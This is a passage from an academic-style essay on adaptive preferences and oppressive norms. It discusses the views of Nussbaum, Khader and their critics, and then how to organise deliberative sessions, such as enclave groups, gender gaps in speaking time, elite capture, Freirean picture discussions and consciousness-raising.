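Terlazzo objects that this withholds one kind of respect. She distinguishes primary recognition respect, which means letting people live by their own convictions, from secondary recognition respect, which means treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum shows the first, since she doesn't force anyone to use an opportunity. But a state that officially declares what makes a life fully human denies citizens the second, because it also declares that those who disagree are wrong about their own lives. Terlazzo contrasts the rule in the US Constitution that each state has two senators with the claim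 in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. People can live under the rule about senators without accepting any moral truth behind it, whereas the claim about equality implies that citizens who reject it hold false moral beliefs.

The objection matters most when someone has thought hard about her preference. Terlazzo imagines a woman who sincerely finds uncut female genitals ugly and wants to have hers cut. Suppose she formed this preference while growing up deprived, but later gained every opportunity on the list, reconsidered and still wanted the operation. On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, her preference would remain adaptive until she changed it. If adaptation requires deprivation, the same preference could be non-adaptive in a woman from a privileged background. The state would then trust the privileged woman's judgement but never the judgement of the woman who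 had already suffered more.

Nussbaum answers this in outline. From the late 1990s she presented the list as a political agreement that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept as a basis for constitutional guarantees without agreeing on what makes a life good. Terlazzo replies that Nussbaum never fully made the change, because she kept describing the capabilities as what makes a life "fully human". Even if Terlazzo is right, she is objecting mainly to how Nussbaum justifies the list. A government can open schools to girls as a rule of shared political life without judging the convictions of people who oppose this. Terlazzo would keep similar lists as working guides to what prevents people from forming considered preferences. She suggests calling a preference adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to hold it after reflecting in better circumstances.

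The philosopher Alison Jaggar, in *Reasoning about Well-being* (2006), objects that Nussbaum's justification of her list appears circular. Nussbaum decides whose desires are informed enough to support the list, so she can set aside anyone who disagrees with it. Terlazzo gives some grounds for this suspicion by quoting Nussbaum, who calls preferences that conflict with the list "corrupt and mistaken".

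According to Jansson, Nussbaum replies that the list reflects a consensus across cultures and is open to change. Neither reply is enough unless dissent can change the list. Organisers who use a list could reduce the problem by recording which items participants reject, publishing their reasons, and giving someone other than the list's author the power to revise it.

### Khader's thin standard

Khader sets out her approach, deliberative perfectionism, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She writes mainly about public institutions that work with poor and oppressed women in the global South. Like Nussbaum, she starts from an idea of flourishing, a good human life, that doesn't depend on what a given person happens to want. But she keeps the idea vague and minimal, and the practitioner and the woman work out together what it requires in her case. The philosopher Ann Cudd,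 reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Khader's definition of an adaptive preference. Khader calls such preferences "inappropriately adaptive", and a preference has to meet three conditions to be one:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

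The word "basic" in the first condition excludes preferences that merely fall short of an excellent life. The second condition doesn't say that bad circumstances caused the preference because, Cudd explains, Khader doesn't want to portray the women as mere victims of their conditions. The third condition is a prediction, which the practitioner may get wrong. If a woman has examined her preference and lived in better conditions but still keeps it, it no longer fits the definition. On Terlazzo's reading, Nussbaum gives her no such way to escape the classification.

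Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require adaptive preferences to be irrational or unconscious. She also rejects the common idea that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, arguing that it picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance (Khader 2009). A practitioner who thinks that a woman is not directing her own life may try to repair her thinking or persuade her to drop her whole system of values, when she mostly needs better options. Cudd objects that treating someone as lacking autonomy might be disrespectful or useless even if she does lack it. This objection seems correct about what autonomy is, but it does less to weaken Khader's advice about what practitioners should do.

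### From suspicion to response

Khader gives the example of a woman who risks exposure to HIV because she doesn't want to anger her husband. Suppose a health worker meets such a woman and at first knows only that she has sex without condoms, even though her husband may be infected.

The health worker starts with a suspicion because the first two conditions seem to hold. A serious risk of disease is inconsistent with basic flourishing, and the woman is poor and depends on her husband's income. But the health worker may be wrong about the facts. The husband may have tested negative, or the woman may never have learnt how the virus spreads. If she lacks information, the health worker should give it to her and see what she does before drawing conclusions about what she wants.

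The next step is to find out what she is choosing between, which is where outsiders are most likely to make the mistakes Khader warns about. The health worker asks what would happen if the woman insisted on a condom. She says her husband might beat her or stop giving her money. She is accepting one danger to protect her income and physical safety. She isn't indifferent to her health or failing to stand up for herself. The health worker correctly suspected that something was harming her, but misjudged her preference.

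They then deliberate about what she would consider a good life and what stands in the way. The health worker can ask whether she would use condoms if she could do so without being hurt or losing money. If she says yes, there is no preference to change. But if she answers that a wife has no right to refuse her husband, this looks more like an inappropriately adaptive preference, and the two can examine it together. Khader argues that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to seek their own good in some respects but not others. The same woman may be secretly saving money or refusing to let her husband hit their daughter. The health worker can ask why she stands firm on those matters but not on condoms, a question that would not occur to an outsider who assumed she had no sense of her own worth.

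The health worker could also mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one. *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* criticises Western feminists for comparing other cultures with an idealised West, and recommends asking which forms of power actually advance gender justice. The woman may rely on her mother-in-law to restrain her husband. A health worker who sees living with in-laws as subordination might encourage her to move out, and she would then lose her best protection.

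Finally, the health worker and the woman choose a response together. If the woman is making a reasonable trade-off, Khader recommends changing her conditions, not her preferences. An income of her own might help, but the health worker could be wrong about this too. Khader criticises microcredit programmes that count extra income as empowerment, citing a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she earns more. Cudd objects that this makes the woman hostage to her husband's reactions, and that the response should be to raise her income and reduce the violence as well. The woman probably knows better than the health worker which has to come first. If the problem lies partly in what she thinks a wife may refuse, they can keep discussing it, but Khader rules out forcing her to change.

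If the woman becomes safer and starts using condoms, that is further evidence for what she said about her reasons. If she still doesn't use them, the health worker should ask whether the new conditions are as good as they look from outside before concluding that she prefers the risk.

### Objections to Khader's approach

Some philosophers would not describe the woman in this example as having an adaptive preference until she said that a wife has no right to refuse. Cudd asks why anyone would use the term for a rational choice made under bad conditions, when nothing is wrong with the preference itself. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes the same point with the case of a mother who can't feed her daughter and marries her off because the girl needs a husband with money to survive. It argues that forced trade-offs like this are not adaptive preferences, and proposes reserving the term for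 psychological traits. The narrower usage seems safer, because if a practitioner records that the mother has an adaptive preference, a colleague who reads the notes may offer her counselling when she needs food.

Terlazzo believes her objection about respect also applies to Khader, because Khader too relies on a view of the good that the woman may reject. Khader's third condition partly addresses this objection, since a woman who reconsiders in better circumstances and keeps her preference no longer has an adaptive preference. But under the first condition, what she wants is still inconsistent with her flourishing, and a public institution that agreed would be contradicting her about her own good. Terlazzo objects to the state doing this, not to individuals doing it, so her objection would apply more strongly to a ministry that adopted Khader's standard than to a health worker who privately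 disagreed with a patient.

Khader's approach works best when the woman and the practitioner both want her to flourish and disagree only about what that involves. Khader admits that some people really do not want to flourish and that these cases are difficult for her. Cudd suggests looking at how their preferences affect others. A woman who accepts her own subordination may help keep other women subordinate, which gives outsiders a reason to care about the norm that doesn't depend on overruling her about her own life.

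### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

In the examples so far, a statement like "girls don't need school" could mean several things. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, a paper in *Hypatia*, supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing "preference" with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. The distinction affects what organisers should do. A mother who keeps her daughter at home may believe that educated girls can't find husbands, which the organisers can check. She may choose to keep her there because the road to school is dangerous, in which case they can look for safer transport. Perhaps neither she nor her daughter desires schooling, and a visit to a school might change that. Or one of her values may be that a decent woman's life belongs in the home.

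According to the paper, adaptive values are the most disruptive to change, because they are central to a person's sense of who she is and what makes her life meaningful. Trying to change them can cause inner conflict, distress and a reduced ability to act. Correcting the mother's belief about husbands might embarrass her, but persuading her that a decent woman may live differently could make her doubt how she has spent her life.

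Any procedure based on discussion also has difficulty with what moral psychologists call sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to weigh against anything else. People who hold such a value see even deliberating about it as a violation. A facilitator may think it is neutral to ask a group to compare the benefits of female modesty with those of a second income, but some participants may feel that answering is itself wrong.

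The paper concludes that organisers should count these costs when they decide whether to intervene and how. This seems right, but the costs of leaving a value alone also matter, and they may fall on somebody else. The mother's distress is a reason to intervene gently, but her daughter's lost schooling is still a reason to intervene. People who benefit from a norm also have an incentive to call it sacred, since that puts it beyond question. Values often rest on beliefs, too. If the mother thinks her religion forbids girls to study, a religious scholar she trusts may be able to tell her that it doesn't, without asking her to weigh her faith against anything.

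### Which errors each design risks

Organisers can mistakenly approve an oppressive norm, or condemn people for wanting something that is all right for them. The three designs carry different risks of each mistake, as the education ban shows.

An open discussion is the most likely to approve the ban, especially if nobody present has known an educated woman or if the people who gain from the ban do most of the talking. It is less likely to condemn a harmless way of life, because participants can explain it. A practical consequence of Jansson's criticism is that this protection is weaker for people who live by tradition and don't argue for it.

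Organisers who follow Nussbaum's list would almost certainly reject the ban. They could still overlook a harm that isn't on the list, such as a local form of humiliation that only the people who suffer it would recognise. They are also more likely to dismiss considered disagreement, and less likely to notice that they have, because they have already decided it doesn't count.

Khader's approach depends heavily on what the practitioner notices. If a norm looks normal to her, she may never become suspicious, and the deliberation won't start. If she suspects too much, the woman can correct her, as in the HIV example, but this works only if the practitioner accepts the correction. The third condition refers to better circumstances without specifying how good they have to be, so a stubborn practitioner could always claim that the woman would change her mind if her life improved a little more. To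 prevent this, the practitioner could write down beforehand what improvements she thinks would be enough, and drop the claim if the woman has them and still disagrees.

The designs can also be combined, with the choice in each case depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Opening a school to women does little harm to a woman who doesn't want to attend, so a government can reasonably rely on a list of entitlements without waiting for her to agree. Trying to change her mind about what a decent woman does is riskier, so the organisers should rely much more on what she concludes after talking it through.

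## Choosing who takes part and limiting unequal influence

A woman's conclusions about a norm depend partly on who discusses it with her. For example, a young wife who must ask her mother-in-law before leaving the house may call the rule reasonable in front of her mother-in-law, complain about it to other young wives, and say nothing at a meeting called by the village head. Organisers therefore have to make several decisions before the discussion starts, any of which can change its outcome: whom the norm affects, how to hear from people who have left or are afraid to come, how to recruit participants, and whom to group together.

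### Who counts as affected

The people with the best claim to judge a norm are those it restricts or harms. But organisers can't select participants by harm, because the group is supposed to work out whether the norm harms anyone. If they invite only women who say the rule hurts them, they have largely decided the outcome in advance. It is safer to start with the people the rule binds, because villagers can usually agree on who those people are even if they disagree about the rule. Here that means young wives, and arguably the girls who will marry into the same arrangement in a few years.

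The mother-in-law is a harder case because she enforces the rule and benefits from it, but she probably also spent years under it and knows things about it that a bride of six months doesn't. If the organisers leave her out, they lose that knowledge, but her daughter-in-law may hold back if the two are in the same group. Husbands have an interest too, so on the argument from legitimacy they should have a say at some point, but this doesn't entitle them to attend every meeting.

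Organisers can never draw an exact boundary around the people a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who took part. Organisers can at least publish their list and let anyone they have missed ask to join.

### People who have left, and people who dare not come

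Women who found the rule unbearable may have divorced, gone back to their parents or moved to a city. Suppose 100 women married into a village and 20 left, 18 of them because they objected to the rule. If 24 of the 80 who stayed also object, a meeting of those 80 would find 30% opposed, although 42% of all the women who lived under the rule objected to it. The women who left can also describe life without the rule, which the others may never have seen. But they won't have to live with the verdict, which seems a good reason to ask for their testimony without giving them a vote.

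Women who are afraid to attend a meeting won't respond to an open invitation. Someone they trust can visit them at home, or a local women's organisation can pass on what they tell it. Anyone who speaks for others may leave out things she finds awkward to repeat, so the organisers should read a summary of her account back to some of the women it describes. Removing names gives little protection in a small village, where neighbours can identify a woman from a detail such as a broken arm. Each woman should therefore decide which details the organisers may repeat.

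### Random selection or invitation

If organisers simply announce a meeting, they will mostly attract people who are used to meetings. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) write in *Deliberative democracy and inequality* that people in the United States who volunteer for organised public discussions are disproportionately white, well-off college graduates. Drawing names at random avoids this and makes it difficult for a village head to fill the room with his relatives.

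Random selection represents small groups less reliably. If young wives make up 10% of a village and the organisers draw 12 names from the whole adult population, there is a 28% chance of drawing no young wife and a 38% chance of drawing exactly one. About two times in three, the young wives, whom the rule binds, would have at most one person to speak for them. The organisers can avoid this by drawing names from a list of all the young wives.

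Invitation reaches people who would ignore a letter from a stranger, but it gives influence to whoever does the inviting. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond studied a panel whose organisers dealt with this partly by involving many groups in recruitment. They sent application forms to about 80 social service agencies and community organisations, received 95 applications, and turned down anyone who worked for or belonged to an organisation that had already taken a public position on the issue. Village organisers might not find 80 organisations, but they can ask the midwife, the schoolteacher and the savings group separately for names and compare the lists.

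### Separate groups, mixed groups, or one and then the other

An enclave group is a discussion group made up only of members of a disadvantaged group. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that people with little power need to move back and forth between protected enclaves, where they can develop ideas with encouragement, and more hostile settings, where they can "test those ideas against the reigning reality". In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls the discussion spaces that subordinated groups create for themselves subaltern counterpublics. Her example is American feminists, who developed terms such as "date rape" and "sexual harassment" through their own journals, bookshops and meetings, then used them to argue with everyone else. Carmita Wood and the women she met with formed such a counterpublic.

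Cass Sunstein makes the main argument against enclaves, which is that they risk group polarisation. When people who already lean one way discuss an issue together, they tend to end up further in the same direction. One cause is that most of the arguments they hear support the side they started on. Another is that people don't want to be seen disagreeing with the group, so doubters keep quiet. Sunstein particularly worries that members of disadvantaged enclaves will come to mistrust everyone outside.

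Polarisation could be a problem in either direction for groups that judge norms. An hour together may leave the young wives angrier than the facts warrant if most of them already resent the rule, or more accepting of it if most already accept it. In the second case, an organiser who expected the enclave to free them from the norm will have helped to entrench it. A shift towards an extreme isn't always a mistake, though. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond observe that calling for the abolition of slavery was an extreme position in the United States in the early 1800s. Sunstein himself accepts that low-status people often stay quiet in mixed groups, and that some isolation helps to produce ideas that society would otherwise never hear.

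How much a group polarises probably depends on whether its members share an opinion about the issue, a position in relation to it, or a sense of identity. Young wives share a position, but some may defend the rule while others hate it. If the organisers recruited through a campaign against the rule, the members would share an opinion, as they typically do in the groups that experimenters assemble to study polarisation.

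Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond tested an enclave in Silicon Valley in 2006. The organisers asked 12 people to make recommendations on public broadband networks. All belonged to groups with little home internet access, such as poor, elderly, disabled or rural people. Over three weekends they read a briefing paper, questioned experts and wrote recommendations, which needed everyone's agreement. Another 15 people, who didn't deliberate, served as a comparison group.

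At first, two-thirds of the panel's members could explain how broadband differs from dial-up. A month afterwards more than 90% could, a rise of 25 percentage points, compared with 7 in the comparison group. Members also became more aware of their disagreements. After the first weekend many could not name a disagreement, but by the end all 12 could, and most still felt comfortable with the discussion. They argued at length about whether poor households should get free service. Some feared that a free service would be worse, while a few refused to give up the idea. They settled on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service.

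This is encouraging but weak evidence about oppressive norms. The sample was only 12 people, with no mixed panel for comparison, so the researchers claim only that an enclave need not polarise. Seven of the 12 had college degrees. Broadband was also a new issue on which few people had fixed opinions, and nobody had grown up believing it was wrong to have it. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund made the missing comparison in *Talking with like-minded people*, randomly assigning 207 people to like-minded or mixed groups. However, they sorted people by their views on immigration, and people who agree about immigration may still differ widely in social status.

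The organisers of the broadband panel made sure that at least half its members already had broadband at home, so that the group could judge from experience whether it was worth having. An enclave of young wives likewise needs a few members who have lived without the norm under discussion, perhaps because they grew up in another village or their mothers-in-law never enforced it.

In most cases it is probably best to start with an enclave and follow it with a mixed meeting. In the enclave the young wives can find out what they think and which reasons they want to give. In the mixed meeting they hear objections they hadn't considered, and the people whose cooperation they need hear from the wives. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond also want members to encounter outside views before the enclave, as the panel did through its briefing paper and experts. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and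 Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael 2016) describes several ways to build such groups into larger forums, with examples from a series of American dialogues on racism. The mixed meeting carries a risk that public forums in California don't, because the young wives go home with their mothers-in-law afterwards. The wives should decide whether it takes place at all, and they may prefer to send an unsigned written list.

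### How inequality shows in talk

Including people in a discussion doesn't give them equal influence. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) measured how much each person spoke in an experiment with 470 Americans in 94 groups of five. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes, then voted by secret ballot. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether its decision had to be unanimous or only needed a majority. They recorded each person on a separate track and calculated each person's share of the talking, with 20% being an equal share.

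| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In five-person groups deciding by majority rule, a lone woman talked about three-fifths as much as the average man. Requiring unanimity removed most of that gap, apparently because people then knew the group couldn't decide without them. But it encouraged outnumbered men in the same way, and a lone man among four women talked far more than his share. Under majority rule, the gap closed only when four of the five members were women. The researchers had not predicted that it would remain with three women, and they think this may be chance, since each combination of decision rule and gender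 mix had only six to ten groups. Women talked longest in groups without men.

People who talked more also seemed more influential. After the discussion, each member named the person who had influenced the group most. In majority-rule groups with only one woman, she was never the person named most often. When women were a minority, a woman was named most often in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. When women were a majority, this happened in 73% of groups under majority rule and 53% under unanimity.

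Interruptions help to explain this. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant sorted the recorded interruptions into supportive ones, which agreed with the speaker or finished her thought, and negative ones, which objected or changed the subject. They estimate that under majority rule, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative when women were fewest, and less than 20% when women were most numerous. The treatment of men didn't change with the make-up of the group. Lone women under majority rule gave others some of the most encouragement in the experiment and received the least. The more negative the balance of interruptions a woman received, the less influential others thought she was. In mixed groups she also thought herself less influential, but in all-women groups negative interruptions had no clear effect on how influential she thought she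 was.

The simplest lesson for organisers is to avoid having only one or two women in a group that decides by majority. Requiring unanimity is less suitable for changing oppressive norms than for the experimenters' budget question, because a single husband could veto any change to a rule that benefits him. A mixed meeting might do better with a large majority of women, or with no vote. The results are limited because all the participants were white Americans, most did not know each other, and nobody moderated. The gaps may well be larger in a village, where a young wife has more to fear from her husband's mother than she would from a stranger in a laboratory.

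Village assemblies in rural India provide evidence from meetings with real consequences. The constitution requires these assemblies, known as gram sabhas, where residents can question officials and ask for public works. In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) used language-processing software to analyse transcripts of assemblies in South India. They measured whether people spoke, set the agenda and got a relevant answer from officials. Residents did challenge officials and demand information, but women did worse than men on all three measures. Some villages had to reserve the presidency for a woman. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that this did little to make women more likely to speak, but it made officials more likely to respond to women who spoke.

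Women's self-help groups, which are small savings groups that meet regularly, also work as a kind of enclave, but they seem to have almost the opposite effect. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy and colleagues studied assemblies in Tamil Nadu where a government programme had organised such groups. More women attended, and the groups gave them the confidence to speak more often and for longer, but they were no more likely to steer the discussion or get a relevant answer from officials.

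If each measure supplies what the other lacks, organisers should try them together, as a recent project does. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Elevating Women's Voices in Policymaking in India*, researchers and an Indian foundation designed training and a peer network for elected women, along with women-only forums where residents meet their representatives. They piloted the programme in 40 local governments with money awarded in 2023, and in 2025 won funding for a randomised trial in two states. They have not yet reported results.

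### What development projects learnt about capture

Elite capture happens when people who already hold local power take control of a participatory process or its benefits. Development agencies encountered this problem on a large scale after they adopted participatory methods. In *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected criticisms from people who had used these methods. Cooke and Kothari ask whether facilitators override local decision-making that people considered legitimate, whether group discussion strengthens those who are already powerful, and whether enthusiasm for participation has driven out methods that would work better.

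Cooke's own chapter adds a warning from social psychology, the Abilene paradox. A Texan family makes a long, hot drive to eat in Abilene, then learns afterwards that nobody wanted to go. Each had agreed because the others seemed keen. This is pluralistic ignorance again, but here a discussion produced it. A group that discusses a norm can therefore reach a unanimous verdict that no member privately holds, and organisers who hoped the discussion would reveal people's real opinions may not notice.

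The anthropologist David Mosse wrote a chapter about a farming project in western India for which he had worked. When staff asked villagers what they needed, the villagers had a fair idea of what the project could provide and asked for that. Staff recorded these requests as local needs and used them to justify what the project already planned to do, which didn't require anyone to lie. Similarly, if an organisation known for opposing child marriage asks villagers what troubles them, they may say child marriage because they know the organisation can help with that, and readily stop saying so when it leaves. Mosse also noticed that participatory exercises were held in public, where influential men could present their own interests as the community's and where women often couldn't easily go.

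Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed almost 500 studies in *Localizing Development* (2012) and found that people who take part in local projects tend to be richer, better educated, better connected and more often male than those who don't. Capture by elites tends to be worse in remote, poor or very unequal places, where oppressive norms are also likely to do most damage. They found little evidence that participation induced by a government or donor, rather than organised by people themselves, builds lasting cooperation.

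*Reshaping Institutions* (2012), by Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel, reports the clearest test of whether a project can change who makes decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 236 villages in Sierra Leone to receive or not receive a programme called GoBifo. The programme gave villages grants of about $4,700 and months of help from facilitators, who encouraged women and young people to take part in choosing projects. One of the three people who signed for each village's money had to be a woman.

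To see whether habits had changed, the researchers asked people, but they also offered each village a choice between two gifts, such as salt or batteries, and watched who took part in deciding. The programme villages had better local facilities and more trade, but their women had no greater part in decisions outside the project than women elsewhere. When the researchers returned 11 years after the launch, they found modest positive effects on local institutions, so the original result may have been slightly too pessimistic. Even so, requiring women to take part in the project's own meetings apparently did very little to change how villages made other decisions.

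Organisers can control who speaks in their own sessions. That may be enough to find out what the young wives think of the rule, but it may not give them any more say at home the next day.

### Warning signs during a session

An observer with a watch and a list of names can notice much of this in time to act, though the counts will be rough. Even with recordings, Mendelberg and her colleagues' two coders agreed on only 79% of cases when judging whether an interruption was negative. Most of the remedies below are reasonable inferences from the evidence, and researchers have tested few of them individually.

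| What the observer notices | What the organisers can do |
|---|---|
| Few of the people the rule binds have come, or they have come with someone who supervises them. | Change the time or place, visit them at home, or hold a separate group. |
| One or two people do most of the talking. In a group of ten, anyone above 30% has three times an equal share. | Ask each person in turn, or divide the group so that people of similar status sit together. |
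| People keep interrupting the same members to object or change the subject. | Have the facilitator give the floor back at once. If it continues, meet without the interrupters. |
| Nobody answers a low-status member's point, or the group takes it up only when someone else repeats it. | Write each point on the board when it first comes up, and get a reply before moving on. |
| Everyone agrees within minutes, and nobody can name a disagreement. | Collect answers privately before resuming, and bring in someone who has lived without the rule. |
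| The group's complaints match what the organisers are known to fund. | Promise in advance that aid won't depend on the verdict, and use a facilitator from another organisation. |
| People change their answers when a particular person walks in. | Stop the discussion, and ask the question again later in private. |

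## Running sessions in which people can notice and name a norm

A facilitator who begins by asking "Is it harmful that you have to ask before going out?" will probably learn little, even in a well-chosen group of young wives with no mother-in-law listening. A wife who has never known a household without the rule may find the question as odd as being asked whether the rainy season is harmful. Another may feel that something is wrong but have no word for it, a gap that Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. A third may have the words but keep quiet because her husband's cousin is in the room. They can all also guess from the question what the facilitator suspects, so even a "yes" is hard to interpret.

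Educators and feminists have developed two main ways to help people identify oppressive norms without asking about them directly. Paulo Freire showed people pictures of situations like theirs, while consciousness-raising groups collected their members' own stories.

### Freire's pictures

In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, Freire criticises "banking education", in which teachers deposit ready-made knowledge in passive students. He proposes that teachers instead find out what already concerns people and present it back to them as a problem to solve. He was planning adult education for peasants and the urban poor, but organisers can use the same steps to examine a norm such as the young wives' rule.

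The team starts with an informal meeting, where it explains its aims and how it will use the results. If people agree, it recruits local volunteers as fellow investigators. Team members then visit repeatedly, watch people at work, at meetings and at home, and write down the expressions they hear. They look for generative themes, Freire's term for the concerns, hopes and conflicts through which people understand their situation. In the wives' village, they might notice that young women answer every invitation with "I'll see if they let me".

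Next, the team turns some of its findings into sketches or photographs. Freire says that people must be able to recognise the scene from their own lives, and that its point must be neither so obvious that the picture becomes propaganda nor so obscure that it becomes a guessing game. A drawing of a bride weeping behind a barred window would be too obvious. A better one might show a young woman in a doorway holding a feverish child, an older woman shelling peas in the yard, and the road to the clinic behind them.

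Groups of up to 20 people then discuss the pictures. Freire wanted enough groups to include a tenth of the area's population, so a village of 600 would need three. The facilitator asks what is happening in the picture and why, and then questions the group's answers. Suppose the wives say that the young woman is waiting for permission because her mother-in-law would otherwise be angry, and that her mother-in-law would be angry because the neighbours would say she can't control her son's wife. The group has described a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, since the mother-in-law enforces the rule partly because of what she thinks others expect of her. If the wives had instead traced the problem to cooking that nobody else was free to do, they might need help with the housework more than a change in the rule.

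People in these sessions don't always discuss causes. Freire reports that Gabriel Bode, a Chilean civil servant, used the method with peasants and found that they often digressed and almost never connected their needs with the causes of those needs. Bode got better results by keeping a simple main picture on the screen and projecting related ones beside it. The wives' facilitator could add a picture of the same young woman walking alone in her parents' village, and one of the mother-in-law as a bride thirty years earlier.

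Afterwards the team goes over recordings of the discussions with the volunteers and some of the participants, who can correct its interpretation. It then takes the themes back to the community for further discussion, which Freire thinks should lead to action. For instance, the wives might ask for a month's trial in which nobody needs permission to take a sick child to the clinic.

Freire illustrates the advantage of pictures with a session in Santiago. An investigator studying alcoholism showed tenement residents a scene of a drunk man walking down the street and three young men talking on a corner. The residents said that the drunk was the only useful person there, because he was coming home from a day's work for low wages and was worried about his family. They called him a decent worker and a drinker like themselves. Freire thinks they might have denied drinking if the investigator had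 asked them directly. That is only his guess, and the investigation was never finished, but the residents did connect drinking with exploitation, and they admired the man the investigator had presumably meant as the problem.

### Consciousness-raising groups

Kathie Sarachild's 1973 talk *Consciousness-Raising* describes how the practice began in the group New York Radical Women. One member, Ann Forer, said she thought a lot about being attractive, and listed ways women pretended for men's benefit, such as playing dumb and always being agreeable. Sarachild had already read a good deal about women's oppression, but Forer's remarks deepened her understanding of it. When another member proposed studying the scientific literature on sex differences, Sarachild objected that their opponents would just quote other studies. The group decided to discuss its members' lives topic by topic, including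 childhood, jobs and motherhood, and to test what they read against their own experience.

Sarachild's outline of the method, *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising* (1968), suggests going around the room with a key question. Each woman describes what happened to her, how she felt then and how she feels now. The others question her, and the group looks for what the accounts have in common, even where women reacted in opposite ways. Sarachild later stressed that the purpose was to analyse women's situation, not to provide therapy. She also disliked rigid rules such as "no generalizations", because the group wanted to arrive at truer generalisations.

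The young wives could each describe the last time they wanted to go somewhere and didn't. One missed her sister's wedding, and another dropped out of the savings group. A third says nothing has ever stopped her, because her mother-in-law always says yes. Her account is useful too, because she still has to ask. It raises the question of whether the others object to having to ask or only to being refused.

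Sarachild disagrees with Freire about when a group should think about action. Freire believes that reflection without action turns into idle chatter. Sarachild warns against requiring action in advance, because women who fear having to act on what they say will mention only what they are ready to act on. Her advice seems safer for the young wives, who might have to confront their in-laws. The group can leave planning until everyone has spoken and make it optional.

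The 1968 outline lists other reasons women stay silent, including loyalty to a husband, fear of losing a job, and fear of looking stupid. Under the outline, the group works out which fears are justified and organises itself so that speaking is relatively safe. Another fear is feeling that one's past was wasted. This could affect the mothers-in-law especially, since someone who obeyed a rule for twenty years may not want to learn it was pointless.

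The outline also has a serious weakness, because a facilitator who relied on its list of "classic forms of resisting consciousness" could dismiss almost any defence of a norm as resistance. The list includes believing that one has power in a traditional role or has found an adequate personal solution. Narayan's women in Delhi, who valued the standing that seclusion gave them, could fit the first description. Sarachild herself counts "preordained conclusions" as an error, but her group always asked who had an interest in maintaining the oppression in their lives, which assumes that they were oppressed. Encyc's *Consciousness raising* summarises a related criticism by the feminist writer Ellen Willis. She thought the groups were the movement's most successful way of organising, but that their emphasis on personal experience concealed "prior political and philosophical assumptions".

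### Naming sexual harassment

The term "sexual harassment" came out of this kind of discussion. Erin Blakemore writes for History.com that Cornell University hired the journalist Lin Farley in 1974 to teach a class on women and work. According to The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?*, Farley held a consciousness-raising session in which she asked her female students about their jobs. She recalls that every one had been fired or had to quit after rejecting a boss's advances. In 1975 Carmita Wood, the Cornell administrator who had given "personal" reasons for leaving her job, came to Farley with her own story.

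In April 1975, the press release *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975) announced a new organisation, Working Women United, and a public meeting where women could describe what had happened to them at work. Its title still used "exploitation", but its text contained one of the earliest printed uses of "sexual harassment". Farley says she chose the phrase because it was the closest she could find to describing the whole range of behaviour. Hundreds of women came to the meeting on 4 May, according to History News Network's *Until 1975, 'Sexual Harassment' Was the Menace With No Name*. Farley later wrote that because what the man did "had a name", women no longer had to explain at length why they had left a job.

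The norm was roughly that a woman should put up with such treatment or leave without making a fuss. The name drew attention to the boss's conduct rather than to the woman's failure to get along with him.

But Farley's students had already rejected their bosses' advances and Wood had already left her job, so they did not need a group to tell them that they minded. The case is good evidence that a group can end people's isolation and give them words they lacked, but weaker evidence that it can help someone like Jayamma, who saw nothing wrong with her wages. Forer's remark about being attractive is closer to Jayamma's case, because it made her listeners reconsider behaviour they had taken for granted. We also cannot tell from Farley's class how common harassment was, because her students had enrolled in a course on women and work and she was recalling the session decades later.

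Naming the harm did not end it either. In a 2017 article quoted by the Californian radio station CapRadio, Farley complained that the term had been "co-opted, sanitized" and that the behaviour was still everywhere.

### Tools that make it easier to speak

A young wife may be willing to discuss a woman in a story but not herself. She may also find it easier to mark on a map where she goes than to say that she feels confined. Many tools of this kind come from participatory rural appraisal. *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (Chambers, 1994) contrasts this approach with the earlier rapid rural appraisal, in which outsiders mostly extracted information for themselves.

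*From an article to a world view* (Participatory Methods, 2026) describes practitioners in India, Nepal and parts of Africa working with large groups who drew maps and graphs in the sand, using stones and branches as symbols. The groups located water pumps, ranked households by wealth, and made calendars showing when planting left time for other activities. Organisers can adapt these exercises to examine norms, though each exercise can also mislead them.

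| Tool | What it can reveal about the wives' rule | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Role play in which a young wife plays the mother-in-law | The reasons and threats people expect to hear, and who gives way | Whether the player means what she says, or is exaggerating to get a laugh |
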